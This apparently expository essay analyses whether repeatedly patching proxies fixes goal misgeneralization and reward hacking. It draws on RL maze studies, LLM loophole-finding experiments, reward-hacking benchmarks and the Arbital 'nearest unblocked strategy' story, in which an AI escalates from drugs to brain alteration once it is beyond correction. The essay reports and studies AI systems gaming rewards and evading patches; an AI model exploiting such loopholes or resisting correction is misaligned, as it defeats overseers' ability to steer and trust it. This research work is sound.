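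Other proxies are harder to anticipate. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the failure and found that changing only the random seed could switch the preference from colour to shape. The paper traces the behaviour to the arbitrary colour channel through which the agent learns to detect its goal. A developer listing likely proxies in advance would probably not think of a colour channel.

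### How far one repair reaches

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. This one change works against both "go right" and "go to the wall", because neither reliably leads to a randomly placed coin. Whether a change counts as patching one proxy at a time therefore depends on how many proxies it makes unreliable.

A repair can also work in cases that weren't in the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. A similar repair worked less well in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position within the upper right corner, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

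Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels must separate the proxy from the true goal before agents stop following the proxy. In two of three simple grid-world tasks, the share was about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough.

Their theory explains why rare corrections can fail. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels separate the goal from the proxy. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can leave the proxy in place. With several proxies, the most informative levels, which separate the goal from all of them, are even rarer. If 10% of levels separate the goal from one proxy and, independently, 10% separate it from another, only 1% separate it from both.

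A later round of training may also leave an old proxy intact. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Most agents then trained on a second goal object. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after this second stage, even when the second goal lacked them.

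If the two goals shared a feature, such as a cross shape, agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage. They also valued the second goal's new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably, so the result of two patches may depend on their order.

This is good evidence that remaining proxies can keep their influence, at least in toy mazes. It is weaker evidence that a patch makes them stronger, because the comparison was with agents that had seen the shared feature only in the second stage, not with the same agents before that stage. Either result is possible in the linear models.

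### Searching for what the patches missed

If a classifier's remaining shortcuts cause an error in one image in a thousand, it will fail at that rate on similar data, because it doesn't choose its inputs. But a system that searches for high-scoring actions can seek out the rare cases where the score is wrong.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a version of this problem in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If programmers penalise the action that a system rates highest, the next-best action may be the most similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

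In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a 100-point penalty for doing so, and it plans to use cocaine instead. They forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on people, and after further patches it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. One more penalty seems to solve the problem. Later, when the AI is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it thinks of altering human brains directly.

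The AI in this story is hard to patch because it has one wrong goal and many ways to achieve it, so it would need a different goal. A classifier that shows the whac-a-mole effect is also hard to patch, because it uses several cues and removing one leaves the rest, but covering every cue could fix it.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem to recur. The system must be searching, so that blocking one option leads it to similar ones. The domain must be so rich that programmers can't be sure they have described all those options. And the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because anyone can check that no other square is nearly equivalent to the centre. Chess doesn't meet the third, because a program can identify a win exactly even though people can't list all the good moves.

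A critic in the comments agrees that this kind of patching looks bound to fail, but doubts that anyone would build an advanced system to maximise a goal minus a list of exceptions. Yudkowsky answers that other designs will probably end up maximising something over a rich range of options too. Language models trained against a reward model are an intermediate case, because nobody writes out their full goal but training does search for outputs that score well.

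In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching in simulated institutions. They trained language models to score well under written rules, without asking them to look for loopholes. After each round, the researchers added rules against the exploits that had succeeded, and strategies that broke those rules earned no reward.

The team continued for 100 rounds in five environments, and the models kept finding loopholes throughout. Many patches addressed the visible form of a strategy but not its mechanism, so later strategies could fit the new wording while working in much the same way. In a separate test, making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times as large delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many of the known ones the models eventually found.

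However, the number of loopholes may overstate how badly patching failed. Most environments reached their highest score early, and later strategies that reused an old mechanism often scored low, so the patches may have lowered the scores from loopholes without stopping the search for more. The evidence also comes from a simulation in which a language model calculated each strategy's consequences and judged whether the strategy matched a known loophole.

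### Four equal proxies

A small example shows how patching can fail several times and then succeed. Suppose a reward model compares two answers to a question. The core cue is which answer is correct, and the four proxies are which answer is longer, has more lists, uses more jargon and sounds more confident. The core cue has a salience of 3, so it points to the better answer about 95% of the time. Each proxy has a salience of 2, so it does so about 88% of the time. The cues are independent given which answer is better.

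Under Alavi's additive rule, the worst case is a pair in which every unpatched proxy favours the worse answer. The better answer's score minus the worse answer's is then $3 - 2u$, where $u$ is the number of unpatched proxies. The four proxies define 16 flip groups. The last column of the table covers pairs whose core cue is right, at the frequencies they had in training.

| Proxies patched | Worst-case margin | Flip groups that fail | Share of ordinary pairs that fail |
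|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | +3 | 0 | 0% |

The second patch illustrates the weak conclusion. It doubles the number of failing groups and makes errors on ordinary pairs about eight times as common. This is due to loss of support, as the newly patched proxy had favoured the better answer in the groups that now start to fail.

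The third patch is a counterexample to the strong conclusion. Each patch raises the worst-case margin by 2, and after the third, the core outweighs the remaining proxies, so every group is correct without a fourth patch. A developer who looked only at ordinary pairs, or only at the worst case, might stop one patch too early, because the second patch looks like a setback on ordinary pairs and like a second failure in a row on the worst case.

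Suppose a language model trains against this reward model. For a hard question, it can easily produce a wrong answer with all four proxies or, with more effort, a correct answer with none. The wrong answer scores 5 points higher before any patch, 3 points higher after one patch, and 1 point higher after two. After the third patch, the correct answer scores 1 point higher.

Training therefore still favours the wrong answer even after the first two patches. The error rate on ordinary pairs would be at most 1.4%, but the language model could learn to produce the failing kind of answer every time. The early patches still have some value, because a separate 2-point penalty for wrong answers would offset a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3 or 5.

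If the model can easily write an answer that is both correct and padded, it will, because that answer scores highest. Optimisation produces wrong answers only where being correct is harder than satisfying the proxies.

### When the patches may never be enough

Patching eventually succeeds in the example because the list of proxies is finite, the patches are correct and the reward model has learned the core. If any of these assumptions doesn't hold, or if the proxies aren't independent, patching can take longer or fail.

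Suppose the four proxies always agree and have a combined salience of 4. If they are equally easy to use, each starts with a weight of 1. Covering one leaves the same evidence in the other three, so their total weight stays at 4 and the worst-case margin stays at −1. After three patches, the last proxy's weight has risen from 1 to 4 and the margin is still −1, so the patches would appear to have achieved nothing even though each was correct. Covering the last proxy raises the margin to 3.

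A patch can also create a new proxy. For example, a rule against certain wording can reward a system for choosing words that merely avoid the rule. Suppose each patch in the original example creates a proxy half as strong as the one it removes. Developers who always patch the strongest proxy would then need seven patches instead of three. If the new proxy is as strong as the old one, the total never falls and the strong conclusion is true.

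Developers also can't patch a proxy they haven't found. In Alavi's networks, covering four shortcuts gave no protection against four others, and redundant shortcuts were hard to detect by changing them one at a time.

If a system has not learned the core feature, patching every proxy leaves it with nothing useful to rely on. The CoinRun critic gave the coin almost no value. Randomly placed coins could repair the agent because they also encouraged it to learn about the coin. A patch that only penalised running to the right would not have done that.

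### Evidence that repeated repairs can work

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) argues for patching a reward function repeatedly. The method trains an agent on a flawed reward, then collects preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference agent. It learns a correction to the reward from these preferences, then trains the agent again. The correction mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the flawed function rated too highly.

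On several reward-hacking benchmarks, this method matched or outperformed the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. Correcting the reward for only a few kinds of action may be enough. But the preferences in these experiments were simulated from the true reward, so they were much more reliable than a developer's guess about what went wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, for a variant of the method, the average shortfall in performance per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out the unlisted proxies that make the strong conclusion plausible.

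Blocking several exploits together has also worked for language-model agents. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a more secure test environment reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. The most effective single measure cut exploits by 41.5%, which would not have happened if agents had always switched to another exploit when one was blocked. A harder test would be to keep training the agents in the secured environment and see whether they found new exploits.

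Developers can also use a worst-case search themselves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods in which an adversary looks for levels with high regret, where the agent does much worse than the best possible agent would. Because the adversary selects levels by regret, developers don't have to identify the proxy in advance. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary selects more levels with the cheese away from the corner.

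In theory, an agent trained to keep its worst-case regret low can't misgeneralise badly on any mix of the available levels. In the experiments, the strongest adversary prevented this failure even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the proxy from the goal. But that adversary had access to the best possible score for every level, and a similar one that had to estimate the score did worse than ordinary training in one of the three tasks. The approach also requires that the adversary can reach the levels that separate the proxy from the goal, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

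Large pretrained models may already represent the intended concept, which is another reason for optimism. If so, a few corrections could teach the model to use that concept, without a separate patch for every proxy. Alavi's bird experiment gives limited support for this, since retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network fixed most of the problem.

Arbital argues that a few examples are unlikely to convey a complex value. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated. This argument is strongest for a system that learns the concept from corrections alone. A model trained on a lot of text about poisons starts with much more information.

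A model doesn't necessarily apply the information it has. When Liu, Mou and colleagues asked their models to assess the loopholes they had found, the models flagged only 37% as exploitative. The prompt-injection repairs described earlier also barely transferred to other benchmarks, even though the models were pretrained.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the argument by planting several proxies in pretrained models of different sizes, telling the people who write the patches about only some of them, and running a new search for exploits after each patch. Four measurements would help distinguish the two conclusions:

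- **The gain from the best exploit after each patch.** If it shrinks to zero, patching is converging, even if the search still finds many minor loopholes. If it levels off well above zero, the strong conclusion becomes more likely.
- **The model's sensitivity to each remaining proxy, relative to the core.** A rise after a patch would point to weight increase and not only loss of support.
- **Reliance on the proxies that the patch writers don't know about.** A decline that is larger in bigger models would support the claim that pretraining helps patches generalise.
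- **Whether late exploits already work on the unpatched model.** If they do, the list of proxies was long from the start and patching may eventually exhaust it. If they work only on the patched model, the next step is to compare what each patch adds with what it removes.
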